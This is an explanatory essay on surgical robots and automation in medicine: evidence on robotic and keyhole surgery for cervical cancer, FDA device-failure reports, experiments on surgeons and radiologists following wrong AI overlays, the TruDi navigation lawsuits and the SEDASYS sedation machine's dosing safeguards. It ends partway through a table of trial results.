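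Over time, ordinary laparoscopy can become unavailable as an alternative to the robot. Complex laparoscopy is hard to learn, and surgeons usually learn it in a fellowship after their main training. Chuchulo and Ali (2023), in *Is Robotic-Assisted Surgery Better?*, write that surgeons without this training can generally do complex keyhole operations with the robot because of its wristed instruments, steady hold and three-dimensional view. This benefits patients who would otherwise need a large cut or another surgeon. But such a surgeon can offer only robotic or open surgery for these operations, so ordinary laparoscopy drops out of the discussion. A commentary in Healio (2018) argued that hospitals should train and employ surgeons who can do keyhole surgery without depending on expensive machines.

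Getting permission to use the robot is easier than mastering it. Most surgeons take an online and a practical course from the manufacturer, then do some operations under supervision. According to Rosen and Edelman, basic proficiency takes 5 to 20 cases, but one study found that surgeons needed at least 150 robotic prostate removals before their cancer results matched those of open surgery. Hospitals also tend to supervise new users on simple operations and then let them do every robotic operation in their specialty.

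Rosen and Edelman recommend that Dr M choose the technique she expects to work best, tell patients how experienced she is with each method, and ignore the hospital's finances. They also want hospitals to build a department that shares the robot instead of collecting individual robotic surgeons. The second suggestion seems more useful because, as they acknowledge, the pressure can be subconscious, and a surgeon can't easily set aside an influence she doesn't notice. Dr M could do more for her future patients by negotiating operating time she can use for any method and by keeping up her laparoscopic skills.

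### Cervical cancer: adoption before a trial

For many operations, choosing the robot unnecessarily only wastes money. In cervical cancer, the preference for keyhole surgery led to more deaths, although most of the evidence concerns laparoscopy without a robot.

The standard operation for early cervical cancer is a radical hysterectomy, in which the surgeon removes the womb and cervix with the surrounding tissue, the upper part of the vagina and the lymph nodes in the pelvis. Keyhole surgery promised less pain and a faster recovery, and retrospective studies, which look back at patients whose doctors had already chosen their treatment, suggested it controlled the cancer as well as open surgery did. Trials had also found it safe for endometrial cancer, which starts in the lining of the womb.

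The robot made keyhole surgery much easier to adopt. Salehi and Falconer (2025), in *Final survival analysis from the LACC trial defines the current standard*, write that keyhole surgery for gynaecological cancers grew rapidly only after 2005, when the FDA approved robotic surgery in gynaecology. Before the results of the first large trial came out, surgeons did nearly 75% of radical hysterectomies by keyhole methods, according to Houston Methodist's *Pivotal cervical cancer study finds open surgery superior to minimally invasive techniques*.

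That trial was LACC, short for Laparoscopic Approach to Cervical Cancer. Between June 2008 and June 2017, researchers at 33 centres around the world randomly assigned 631 women to keyhole or open surgery. They had decided to count keyhole surgery as no worse than open surgery if the share of women alive without a recurrence after four and a half years was at most 7 percentage points lower. Surgeons had to document their experience with the keyhole operation and submit video for review.

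The researchers planned to include 740 women, but the safety committee stopped the trial early because more women were dying in the keyhole group. *Minimally invasive versus abdominal radical hysterectomy for cervical cancer* (Ramirez, Frumovitz and colleagues, 2018) reported the first results, and *LACC Trial* (Ramirez and Coleman, 2024) reported the final analysis.

| Outcome | Keyhole surgery (319 women) | Open surgery (312 women) |
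|---|---|---|
| Recurrences, 2018 report | 27 | 7 |
| Deaths, 2018 report | 19 | 3 |
| Alive without recurrence at 4.5 years, 2018 estimate | 86.0% | 96.5% |
| Recurrences, final report | 37 | 11 |
| Deaths, final report | 28 | 10 |
| Alive without recurrence, final report | 85% | 96% |
| Alive, final report | 90.6% | 96.2% |

In the first report, women in the keyhole group died at about six times the rate of women in the open group. That estimate was based on only 22 deaths and fell to 2.7 times with longer follow-up. The estimate for recurrence or death from the disease stayed close to four times. Salehi and Falconer note that keyhole surgery also lacked its hoped-for advantages, since complications within six months and quality of life were no better than after open surgery.

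Nobody knows for certain why it did worse. Cervical tumours are less enclosed than tumours inside the womb or bladder, so cutting the cervix away from the vagina can expose cancer cells. Some doctors suspect the uterine manipulator, an instrument that surgeons insert through the cervix to move the womb during keyhole surgery. Others blame inexperienced surgeons. Salehi and Falconer call these explanations mainly theoretical. They also point out that all the recurrences in the first report came from 14 of the 33 centres. This might mean that some centres did the operation badly, but with so few recurrences, many centres would have had none by chance.

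Only 50 of the women in the keyhole group had robotic surgery, while 269 had ordinary laparoscopy, according to *Challenges and Controversies in the Surgical Treatment of Cervical Cancer*. That is too few for LACC to show whether the robot is safer than laparoscopy. About six of the 50 women would have had a recurrence if robotic surgery carried the same risk as the keyhole group as a whole, and about two if it were as safe as open surgery, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But LACC can't be used to show that the robot was safe either, and the suspected causes of harm could apply to robotic operations too.

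MD Anderson's *Minimally invasive surgery associated with worse survival for women with cervical cancer* (2018) reports that a second study, which analysed records of women treated in ordinary practice, also found worse survival after keyhole surgery, supporting the trial. MD Anderson is the Texas cancer centre where Pedro Ramirez, LACC's lead researcher, worked.

In 2019, the FDA cautioned against robotic surgery for breast and cervical cancer and urged doctors and patients to discuss the lack of evidence on robotic cancer surgery. Even without a ban, surgeons quickly moved away from keyhole surgery for cervical cancer. *Controversies and Advances in the Personalized Surgical Treatment of Cervical Cancer* cites a study of several institutions in which the keyhole share of these operations fell from 65% to 30% after LACC. *Ramirez*, an interview-based article in The Cancer Letter, reports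 that MD Anderson stopped offering keyhole radical hysterectomy. Ramirez also said that many women referred for the trial had asked for keyhole surgery because their own doctors had told them it was better, though nobody had yet finished a randomised trial.

### Trials of the robot on its own

Salehi and Falconer accept that open surgery is the standard for now, but they think it would be unreasonable to abandon an established technique because of 48 recurrences in one trial. Many hospitals switched from laparoscopy to robots while LACC was running, so its results may have little bearing on current practice. The objection has some merit, but keyhole surgery had become established on weaker evidence than the trial that overturned it, so it makes sense to ask its supporters for further evidence.

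Salehi and Falconer run RACC, a mostly European trial that compares robotic with open surgery for cervical cancer and leaves out ordinary laparoscopy. The first results, from 900 women, came out in October 2026. Complications during surgery affected 5.7% of the robotic group and 10.0% of the open group, according to Karolinska Institutet's *Similar recovery after robot-assisted and open surgery for cervical cancer* (2026). Most of the difference came from less serious events. Within 30 days, 33.4% of the robotic group and 34.8% of the open group had a complication, and overall recovery was similar.

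The robot's early benefits were small, which weakens the case for accepting any extra risk. These results don't show whether the robot is safe for women with cervical cancer, because the researchers are still following patients for recurrences. The funders include cancer charities, public bodies and the Intuitive Foundation, which has ties to the robot's maker.

*ROCC/GOG-3043* (Leitao and Walker, 2025) describes a North American trial that also compares robotic with open surgery. Its target is 840 women, and it measures disease-free survival at three years, with results expected around 2030. Neither trial allows the uterine manipulator, which LACC allowed. If robotic surgery does well in both, surgeons will know that this version of the operation is safe, but not whether the robot or leaving out the manipulator made it safer. Laparoscopy without the manipulator might do equally well.

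### What reports of robot failures can show

Hospitals and manufacturers send reports of suspected device problems to an FDA database called MAUDE. For *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues wrote software to read the free-text descriptions in these reports and checked its results by hand. They found 10,624 reports about surgical robots and their instruments from 2000 to 2013, a period with about 1.75 million robotic procedures in the US. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions.

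Some malfunctions were specific to robotic surgery. In 1,557 reports, broken or burnt pieces of an instrument fell into the patient, and the team usually had to spend time finding them. Another 1,111 reports involved electrical sparks or damaged instrument covers, with 193 injuries, such as burns. In 1,078, instruments did not work as intended, and reporters linked these malfunctions to 52 injuries and two deaths. In a few of these cases, the instruments moved without the surgeon's command or would not stop, which casts doubt on the idea that the surgeon makes every movement.

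Teams abandoned the robot and finished another way in 780 cases, most often because of system errors or problems with the camera image. This requires a surgeon who can operate without the robot and decides to do so in time. In one heart or chest operation, an electronic part failed and the system could not recover. The surgeon continued with someone moving the camera by hand instead of switching to another method. The operation became very long, the gas that holds the chest open leaked away, and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues blame the faulty part, poor training for such failures and possibly the surgeon's decision to continue.

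From 2007 onwards, reports of injury or death in the MAUDE database stayed at roughly 83 per 100,000 procedures, but the database misses many incidents. Hospitals that published their own figures had malfunctions in about 3% of procedures on average, around six times the rate in MAUDE. Manufacturers and distributors filed 98% of the reports, and reporting surged after 2012, when the manufacturer changed its practices and the press began to cover robotic surgery critically. The count can therefore rise because reporting improved, or stay low because incidents went unreported.

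The reports are also poor evidence about causes. Of 86 deaths reported up to 2012, reporters attributed 43 to the inherent risks of surgery and six to mistakes by the surgeon or staff, while 27 reports gave no usable explanation. The database contains no matching reports on operations without a robot, so it cannot show whether those patients would have been safer with another method.

The most important gap for Dr M's problem is that an unwise choice of operation does not look like a device problem. Suppose a woman has a robotic hysterectomy in which every instrument works, and her cancer returns two years later. Her doctors have no malfunction to report, and they can't tell whether open surgery would have prevented the recurrence. Only a comparison of many patients can reveal that kind of harm, as was the case with the muscle damage after ROBODOC operations.

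### Where the robot does as well or better

Salehi and Falconer cite RAZOR, a 2018 randomised trial of bladder removal in which robotic surgery controlled the cancer no worse than open surgery did. They add that neither this trial nor similar ones of keyhole surgery for rectal and endometrial cancer showed any other convincing benefit. This evidence makes the robot a defensible choice for bladder cancer, but does not show that it is better than open surgery.

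In rectal cancer, the robot appears to be about as good as laparoscopy. STITCHES's *Robot matches laparoscopy for rectal cancer survival* (2026) describes a randomised trial of 295 patients at three Korean centres, in which about 92% of each group were alive after five years. The trial was small and long-term survival was not its main outcome, so it can't rule out a modest difference. Similar results are a weak reason to buy a robot for a hospital that already does laparoscopy well. They matter more to surgeons who can avoid open surgery only by using one.

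Newer evidence has also somewhat eased one of the FDA's concerns. HealthDay's *ASBrS* (2026) reports a randomised trial of nipple-sparing breast removal with 37 women in each group. Within 42 days, three women (8.1%) in the robotic group and eight (21.6%) in the open group had serious adverse events. No cancers had returned in either group. These results are encouraging, but the trial was small and recurrences can take years to appear.

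Results for gallbladder removal depend on which patients surgeons select. Rosen and Edelman cite studies in which patients who had robotic surgery left hospital sooner than those who had laparoscopic surgery and did not have more bile duct injuries. But in one study, the robotic group included nobody with an acutely inflamed gallbladder, so it left out the hardest cases.

Whether adoption is justified therefore depends on the operation and on what the robot replaces. In bladder cancer, a randomised trial supports its use by properly trained surgeons, because robotic surgery controlled the disease no worse than open surgery. In Michigan, surgeons came to use the robot for more than a quarter of groin hernia repairs without good evidence that it improved on existing methods. This may have done patients little harm, but it cost more. In cervical cancer, surgeons adopted the robot on the basis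 of studies that could not rule out a higher risk of death.

Some early adoption is unavoidable, because surgeons need practice before a trial of a new technique can be fair. Researchers who start too soon measure beginners' mistakes, but if they wait too long, patients and surgeons have already made up their minds and few will agree to random assignment. Laparoscopic gallbladder removal also spread before anyone had proved it safe. It became the standard operation even though later studies found more bile duct injuries.

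Salehi and Falconer suggest that the new procedure should be available only within the trial while it is running, especially at the hospitals taking part. A hospital that has just bought a robot would then have to turn away some of the patients its advertisements had attracted.

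## Screen guidance: how often surgeons follow a wrong suggestion

During a da Vinci operation, the surgeon decides where to cut by looking at her screen. Software can influence that decision by overlaying the image with a line to cut along, an outline around a duct or a coloured area. One program for gallbladder surgery shows safe areas in green and dangerous ones in red. The surgeon still makes the cut, so safety depends on her noticing when the overlay is wrong.

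In *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?* (Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues, 2026), surgeons rated AI guidance on anatomy during operations as highly useful, although they still make little use of it. But SAGES, an American society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, warns in its white paper *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* that surgeons may passively accept a wrong recommendation and in effect give up their own judgement.

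### How an overlay can be wrong

Some overlays come from software that recognises and outlines anatomy in the live video. Developers train it on images in which experts have outlined the organs. It can mistake one structure for another, or identify a structure correctly but draw its edge in the wrong place.

Developers often grade such software by how much its coloured area overlaps with one drawn by an expert. An overlay can score well on this measure and still be wrong along one edge, which matters a great deal if the surgeon is about to cut there. In *Do segmentation metrics reflect clinical reality*, a study of robotic operations on the oesophagus, 26 surgeons judged the accuracy and usefulness of overlays in video clips so that researchers could compare their judgements with the usual scores. Earlier assessments had lacked this direct input from surgeons.

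Other overlays come from a scan taken before the operation, and these depend on registration, as ROBODOC's milling did. The software can use landmarks such as bony points on the face instead of pins. A tracking system then follows the surgeon's instruments and shows their position on the scan. If someone recorded the landmarks imprecisely, or the patient's head has moved relative to the tracker, the instrument appears in the wrong place on the screen.

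Registration works best on bone, which keeps its shape. Abdominal organs change shape when the surgeon inflates the abdomen with gas and each time she pulls on them. *Perfect registration leads to imperfect performance*, a randomised trial of image guidance, notes that perfect alignment is impossible in a real patient's abdomen, though possible in a simulator.

Registration errors are probably harder to notice than recognition errors. A surgeon who sees a blood vessel coloured in as a bile duct can compare the colour with the tissue under it. But she uses a registered scan mostly to locate things she can't see, such as an artery behind bone. She can touch a visible landmark with an instrument and check that the screen shows it in the same place, but the alignment may be good at that landmark and worse deeper in.

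Some navigation systems also use the registered scan to stop a powered drill when it nears a boundary set in the plan. Dietrich Manzey, co-author of the 2010 review of complacency, and other researchers studied such systems in simulated ear surgery, measuring surgeons' workload and situational awareness as well as their performance. Awareness matters because a surgeon who expects the drill to stop by itself may keep less careful track of where it is, and if the registration is off by a few millimetres, the drill will stop in the wrong place.

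### Nineteen surgeons and 231 decisions

Morais, Filicori and colleagues ran a two-phase experiment, published in *Surgical Endoscopy*, to test whether surgeons catch wrong AI suggestions. According to STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a newsletter summary of the paper, the experiment involved 19 surgeons and 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder removals. Mock AI overlays on the frames suggested where to cut, some correctly and some incorrectly.

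The surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong overlays (60.6%) and 76.9% of the correct ones. They made the right decision (accepting a correct overlay or rejecting a wrong one) 65.4% of the time.

We can calculate the number of correct overlays, N, from these percentages. The surgeons made 28 + 0.769N right decisions out of 71 + N, and that fraction equals 0.654, so N is about 160. This gives the following table.

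| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overlays | 123 | 37 | 160 |
| Wrong overlays | 43 | 28 | 71 |
| All overlays | 166 | 65 | 231 |

Of the 231 overlays the surgeons reviewed, 71 (31%) were wrong. Of the 166 they accepted, 43 (26%) were wrong, so their review lowered the error rate only slightly. The surgeons rejected 65 overlays after looking at the anatomy, and 28 of those were wrong. Rejecting 65 at random would have caught about 20 wrong ones.

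The surgeons also rejected 37 correct overlays, which made up more than half of their rejections. They were right 65% of the time, slightly less than the 69% they would have achieved by accepting every overlay. They therefore relied too little on correct overlays as well as trusting wrong ones too much. A campaign to make surgeons more sceptical could reduce wrong acceptances but increase wrong rejections, unless it also made them better at telling good suggestions from bad.

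However, counting all mistakes equally is unfair to the surgeons. A surgeon who rejects a correct overlay can still find the right place herself, and the patient may lose only a few minutes, but if she accepts a wrong one, she may cut a bile duct. The surgeons rejected about 1.3 correct overlays for each wrong one they caught, and most patients would presumably accept that trade-off. This assumes the surgeon cuts in the right place after rejecting the overlay.

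The proportion of wrong overlays was also much higher than anyone would tolerate in a commercial product. Suppose a better program were wrong in 5% of cases and surgeons accepted its suggestions at the same rates as in the experiment. Of 1,000 overlays, 50 would be wrong, and surgeons would accept 30 of those. They would also reject about 220 of the 950 correct ones. The error rate would fall only from 5% of all overlays to 4% of accepted ones, so the surgeons' review would add very little to the safety the program already provided.

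In practice, surgeons would probably learn to trust a program that was right 19 times out of 20, and would no longer reject almost a quarter of its correct suggestions. The older experiments on complacency suggest that they would also miss a larger share of errors than the surgeons in this study did, although the program would make far fewer of them.

The 60.6% is also imprecise. With 71 decisions, chance alone could move it by about 11 percentage points in either direction. The real uncertainty is larger, because only 19 people made these decisions, and a surgeon who trusts the suggestion on one frame probably trusts it on the next.

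### Would they have made the same mistake anyway?

A surgeon can accept a wrong overlay without showing automation bias, which means following a machine instead of checking for oneself. She might study a confusing frame carefully, choose the wrong place to cut, and then find that the overlay marks the same place. The overlay would not have caused her mistake.

To separate the two, researchers need to know how often surgeons choose the same wrong place without an overlay. If they would do so in 50% of these frames, the overlays added about 11 percentage points to the error rate. If they would do so in 10%, the overlays added about 50 points and did serious harm. The acceptance rates show that the surgeons did not reliably catch wrong suggestions, but not how much the overlays changed their choices.

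Aubreville (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describes an experiment outside surgery in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in an image, once alone and once with AI support. The AI improved their performance overall, but at a rate of 7%, the experts gave up a correct judgement they had made alone and followed incorrect AI advice.

The 7% and 60.6% figures measure different things. Morais and colleagues' 60.6% includes every wrong overlay that a surgeon accepted, whatever she would have thought without it. The 7% from pathology includes only cases in which someone had been right and the AI made them wrong, so it comes much closer to measuring harm caused by the AI. However, it leaves out cases in which a person would have corrected their own mistake but stopped looking because the AI's suggestion matched it.

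The pathologists' estimates also moved towards the AI's number, an effect called anchoring. An expert who would have said 40% alone might say 45% after the AI suggests 60%. Aubreville found moderate anchoring, which became stronger under time pressure. Time pressure also seemed to make the errors worse when experts overturned correct judgements, though it did not make them do so more often.

Surgeons may be prone to anchoring too. A surgeon who distrusts an overlay might still cut closer to its line than she would have without it. A test in which surgeons can only accept or reject the line would not detect this. The effect would be easy to measure by asking surgeons to draw the cut themselves, with and without the overlay.

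Radiologists in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, did worse than the pathologists. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

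The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct rating.

| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference to accuracy when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the beginners, though they still got over half of the cases wrong. A hospital that tested its radiologists only on cases with correct suggestions would therefore conclude that its beginners were nearly as good as its experts.

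The difficulty of reading mammograms is unlikely to explain this result, because the same people did much better on the mammograms with correct suggestions. But like Morais and colleagues, Dratsch's team used a simulated system with an error rate of about 30%. Both experiments are therefore better evidence that clinicians can miss a system's errors than of how often they will miss them with a particular product.

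In the pathology experiment, too, experience was associated with less dependence on the AI, as was belief in one's own ability. That is more encouraging than older automation research, in which both experts and novices showed complacency and automation bias. But experience seems only to reduce the problem, and pathologists who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. A surgeon's confidence when she accepts an overlay is therefore weak evidence that she has checked it.

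It is unclear whether surgeons would do better or worse in a real operation than on still frames. A surgeon who is operating can move the camera, pull tissue aside and clear away more fat before she decides, and she has seen the operation up to that point. This should help her recognise a wrong overlay, and the real consequences of an error could make her more careful. But she is also managing bleeding, instruments and a team, and she may have used the software successfully a hundred times. STITCHES accepts that the experiment can't predict how real systems will perform, but argues that developers should test their tools for automation bias before clinical use. That seems right, since such tests cost little compared with developing the software.

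*Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that AI models that generate text will increase automation bias, because their fluent, assured language conveys more confidence than their answers deserve. None of the studies in the review tested this directly. There is already reason to take the concern seriously in gallbladder surgery. STITCHES reports that targeted prompts made an AI's narration of these operations sound more like a surgeon's but did not make its safety checks reliable.

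### Correct overlays can distract

A correct overlay can also cause harm by drawing the surgeon's attention away from what it doesn't mark. People concentrating on one thing can fail to see another in plain view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness.

Dixon, Daly and colleagues (2013), in *Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation*, tested this on 32 surgeons, who used an endoscope, a thin camera, to find a target point in a cadaver. Seventeen saw the ordinary camera image. The other 15 used augmented reality, which added the contours of the anatomy to the image. The researchers had placed two unexpected findings near the target, a screw and a serious surgical complication.

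The surgeons with augmented reality came closer to the target, with a median error of 2.1 millimetres against 4.1 for those with the ordinary image. But none of the 15 with augmented reality noticed the complication, and one noticed the screw. Of the 17 with the ordinary image, seven noticed the complication and seven noticed the screw. The contours helped the surgeons with the task the researchers had set, but apparently made them worse at noticing anything else.

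In this experiment, help with the routine part seems to have made the surgeons worse at noticing the unexpected. This matters for the common argument that automation is safe with a surgeon in charge, who can watch for the unexpected while the machine handles the routine part. Even without help, ten of the 17 surgeons in the ordinary group missed the complication.

The experiment was small, and later evidence is mixed. Another test of inattentional blindness also found that surgeons missed things on the screen, but a heavier mental load made a significant difference and augmented reality did not. The danger may therefore depend on how busy the overlay is and how much else the surgeon has to do.

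*Perfect registration leads to imperfect performance* tested whether the way software displays guidance makes a difference. Thirty-six experienced surgeons removed a gallbladder on a simulator. They then operated again under one of three randomly assigned conditions: perfectly aligned augmented reality, an unaligned guidance image beside the operating view, or no guidance.

Surgeons in both guided groups caused fewer perforations and serious complications than those without guidance, which supports giving surgeons such help. But the group with the separate image did better than the group with perfect augmented reality, who also found their guidance more distracting. So even without registration error, putting the information over the tissue might not be the best way to show it.

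A separate image might work better than an overlay because the surgeon has to look away from the tissue to see it. She can consult it when she has a question and otherwise ignore it, while an overlay stays in her view. She also has to work out how the image relates to the anatomy, which may keep her from following it automatically. The trial did not establish the reason, though, and simulated bleeding and gallbladders are simpler than real ones.

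*AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, a randomised study from 2026, examined real injuries. Surgeons watched videos of operations and recorded when they thought an injury had occurred. Some saw the plain video, and others saw it with overlays from EUREKA, a program that highlights anatomy.

In one of the videos, recognition was 6.7 percentage points higher with the overlays, but the plausible range ran from 7.4 points lower to 20.8 points higher. The overlays might have helped a lot, done nothing or done slight harm. They did not lead surgeons to report more injuries that hadn't happened, which is mildly reassuring.

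Surgeons without a certificate in endoscopic skill recognised the injury more often with the overlays, but certified surgeons recognised it less often, at 70.4% with the overlays and 84.6% without. The difference among certified surgeons could be due to chance, and the researchers call it speculative that overlays distract experts or disturb their usual way of searching an image. If the difference is real, and if surgeons resemble the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment, the surgeons who would benefit most from an overlay are also the least able to tell when it is wrong.

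### TruDi: reports of injuries in sinus surgery

TruDi is a navigation system for operations on the sinuses, the air-filled spaces in the bones of the face. It shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside the patient's head. Some sinuses lie very close to the brain, the eyes and the carotid arteries, which supply the brain with blood, so an error of a few millimetres can be catastrophic.

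In 2021, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added AI to TruDi, which had been on the market for about three years. The FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change, and has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, according to a Reuters investigation republished by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). According to these unconfirmed reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

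Most of the injury reports allege that TruDi misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. In one, fluid from around the brain leaked from the patient's nose. In another, the surgeon mistakenly punctured the base of the skull. Two patients reportedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Both stroke patients are suing in Texas. In June 2022, a surgeon inflated a small balloon to widen the opening of one of Erin Ralph's sinuses. Her lawsuit claims that TruDi "misled and misdirected" him and that an injury to a carotid artery led to a blood clot and a stroke. Her lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he had no idea he was near the artery. Surgeons later removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell, according to a fundraising appeal.

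Donna Fernihough had the same kind of operation with the same surgeon in May 2023. She claims that her carotid artery burst and that she had a stroke that day. She also alleges in her lawsuit that Acclarent's president wanted AI in the product as a marketing tool, that the surgeon had warned the company of unresolved problems, and that the company aimed for only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the claims in either lawsuit, partly because a court order restricts access to the records.

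The surgeon had been a consultant to Acclarent since 2014 and received more than $550,000 in fees through 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. Companies often pay surgeons who know a device well, so these payments don't show that he used the system for the wrong reasons. But a hospital that relies on its surgeons to notice a product's faults should know if the manufacturer is paying them.

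Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, argues that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It says there is no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused any injury. The lawsuits were still in progress when Reuters published its investigation in February 2026.

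The rise from eight reports to more than 100 is weak evidence against the AI. The two periods are similar in length, at about three and four years, so time alone doesn't explain the difference, but the number of operations might. If surgeons used TruDi ten times as often after 2021, the same risk per operation would produce about ten times as many reports. Reporting habits can also change, as they did with da Vinci, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports of one incident.

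At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal event. It attributed some of the others to problems with displaying data. The company has an interest in that conclusion and would not fully explain each case, but the reports alone are not enough to disprove it.

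There is another reason to doubt whether TruDi's AI caused the injuries. According to Acclarent, the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon has chosen. The injury reports mostly concern the position of the instruments, which in navigation systems normally depends on registration and tracking. TruDi needed both before it had any AI. The new software might still have disturbed them, and Fernihough's lawsuit claims that the AI made the integrated system inconsistent and unreliable. But an ordinary registration error could also have made the screen show the wrong position.

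Which part of the system failed matters little to the patient but a great deal to the manufacturer and the FDA, because removing the AI would not fix poor registration, and better registration would not stop an AI from drawing an artery in the wrong place.

Recalls provide stronger evidence about AI devices in general, because they require a company or regulator to act on a problem. Researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. Of these, 43% came less than a year after the FDA authorised the device, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. Early recalls suggest that testing before sale missed faults that showed up in ordinary use. Most AI devices reach the US market without tests on patients. Five current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that the agency was struggling to keep up after losing key staff.

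Another question in the lawsuits is whether the surgeon could have caught TruDi's error, if it made one. A balloon inside a sinus hides part of the view, and the carotid artery lies behind bone. If nothing in the camera image contradicted the navigation screen, this was not automation bias. But if a quick check against a visible landmark would have revealed the error, he may have trusted the screen too much. To decide which happened, a court would need to establish what the system displayed, where the instrument was and what the surgeon could see.

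## SEDASYS: automated sedation and its withdrawal from the market

SEDASYS, a sedation machine from the Johnson & Johnson company Ethicon Endo-Surgery, took over part of a decision that clinicians had always made about how much of a risky drug to give from one minute to the next. It had no arm and would not count as a surgical robot, but it acted on the patient directly, whereas a surgeon who follows a navigation screen still has to move the instrument herself.

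SEDASYS gave propofol to patients having a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera, or an upper endoscopy, which examines the gullet and stomach. Both are unpleasant, so patients usually have moderate sedation, which leaves them drowsy but able to respond to speech or touch. Commonly, a nurse gives midazolam and an opioid painkiller under the direction of the gastroenterologist doing the examination. Propofol wears off faster than these drugs, but too much can put the patient under general anaesthesia, in which she may stop breathing. Propofol has no antidote, and its US label allows only people trained in general anaesthesia to give it.

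Bringing in an anaesthetist is expensive. NEJM Clinician says the practice is not cost-effective for routine endoscopy and that some insurers prohibit it. SEDASYS would let the gastroenterologist's own team give propofol instead. According to *An assessment of computer-assisted personalized sedation*, by Pambianco, Whitten and colleagues, its developers also wanted to make endoscopy less unpleasant and endoscopy units more efficient.

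### How the machine controlled the dose

According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013), SEDASYS used sensors to measure the patient's blood oxygen, heart rate, blood pressure and breathing. The patient also held a handset. When the machine played a sound and made the handset vibrate, she squeezed it to show she was still responsive.

A clinician entered an initial dose rate, limited to 75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. The machine calculated a starting dose from this rate and the patient's weight, delivered it over three minutes, and then continued at the entered rate. It also supplied oxygen and would not pump propofol without it.

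Suppose a nurse sets a rate of 50 micrograms per kilogram per minute for an 80-kilogram patient, or 4 milligrams a minute. The patient's blood oxygen then starts to fall.

| Blood oxygen | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 96% or more | Gives propofol at the set rate and 2 litres of oxygen a minute |
| Below 96% | Raises the oxygen to 8 litres a minute |
| 92% | Sounds a yellow alarm and pauses the propofol; restarts it at a lower rate once the alarm clears |
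| 88% | Raises the oxygen to 12 litres a minute |
| 85% | Sounds a red alarm and stops the propofol until a clinician restarts it |

It also told the patient to take a deep breath, according to BioWorld.

Now suppose her oxygen is fine, but she groans and tries to pull away. The machine does not give her more propofol, but the nurse can press a button for an extra 20 milligrams, as much as the pump would otherwise deliver in five minutes. The extra dose takes about 16 seconds to go in, and the button then stays locked for 90 seconds. The nurse can also raise the continuous rate, but has to wait three minutes between increases, and the patient's responses to the handset limit the size of each increase.

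So the machine could reduce or stop the drug by itself, but it needed a human decision to give more than the clinician had ordered. *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* (Mahmoud and Mason, 2018) also describes a device that could lower the dose but not raise it. The restart after a yellow alarm was a partial exception, since the pump went from zero to a low rate without a new order.

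This makes sense because one of the two possible mistakes is much more dangerous than the other. A false alarm from a loose sensor leaves the patient uncomfortable for a minute or two, and the staff can see it, but a machine that wrongly gives more propofol may stop her breathing.

Low blood pressure, however, set off a red alarm without changing the propofol infusion. The designers chose this because the cause might be a fainting reflex, for which less propofol was the wrong treatment, so a clinician had to work out what was happening.

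The clinician also had more freedom than the machine. She could give an extra dose even during a red alarm for low oxygen, and the machine would only warn her. In the main trial, staff gave at least one extra dose in 77% of colonoscopies with SEDASYS, and extra doses made up 27% of the propofol. The design therefore protected patients better from the machine's mistakes than from the staff's. Blocking extra doses during a red alarm would have removed this difference, but it would also have prevented a clinician who knew that the sensor had slipped from relieving a patient's pain.

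### When stopping is dangerous too

A machine that can reduce a drug on its own, but not increase it, suits tasks in which the patient can do without the drug for a few minutes. In many other tasks, stopping can be dangerous. A surgical patient who has received a muscle relaxant may wake up, unable to move or call out, if her anaesthetic stops. An intensive care patient may depend on a continuous infusion to maintain her blood pressure, and a pump that stopped at a false alarm could kill her. A surgical robot that stops halfway through a cut may leave a bleeding vessel open.

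Even with propofol, stopping the pump may not be enough to rescue a patient. The drug already in the body keeps working, and a blocked airway stays blocked until someone lifts the patient's chin or helps her breathe with a mask. The machine could give staff more time to respond, but they still had to know how, and whether they did became the main dispute over its safety.

### The trial of 1,000 patients

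In *Computer-assisted personalized sedation for upper endoscopy and colonoscopy* (2011), Pambianco, Vargo and colleagues randomly assigned 1,000 adults at eight US centres to SEDASYS or to their centre's usual sedation with midazolam and an opioid. In both groups, a nurse without training in general anaesthesia gave the drugs under a gastroenterologist's direction. One of the five researchers worked for Ethicon.

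The main outcome was a score that combined how often, how far and for how long a patient's blood oxygen fell below 90%. Staying at 85% for 20 seconds would add roughly 100 to the score. The table shows results from the FDA's summary.

| Outcome | SEDASYS | Usual sedation |
|---|---|---|
| Average low-oxygen score, colonoscopy | 17.8 | 98.8 |
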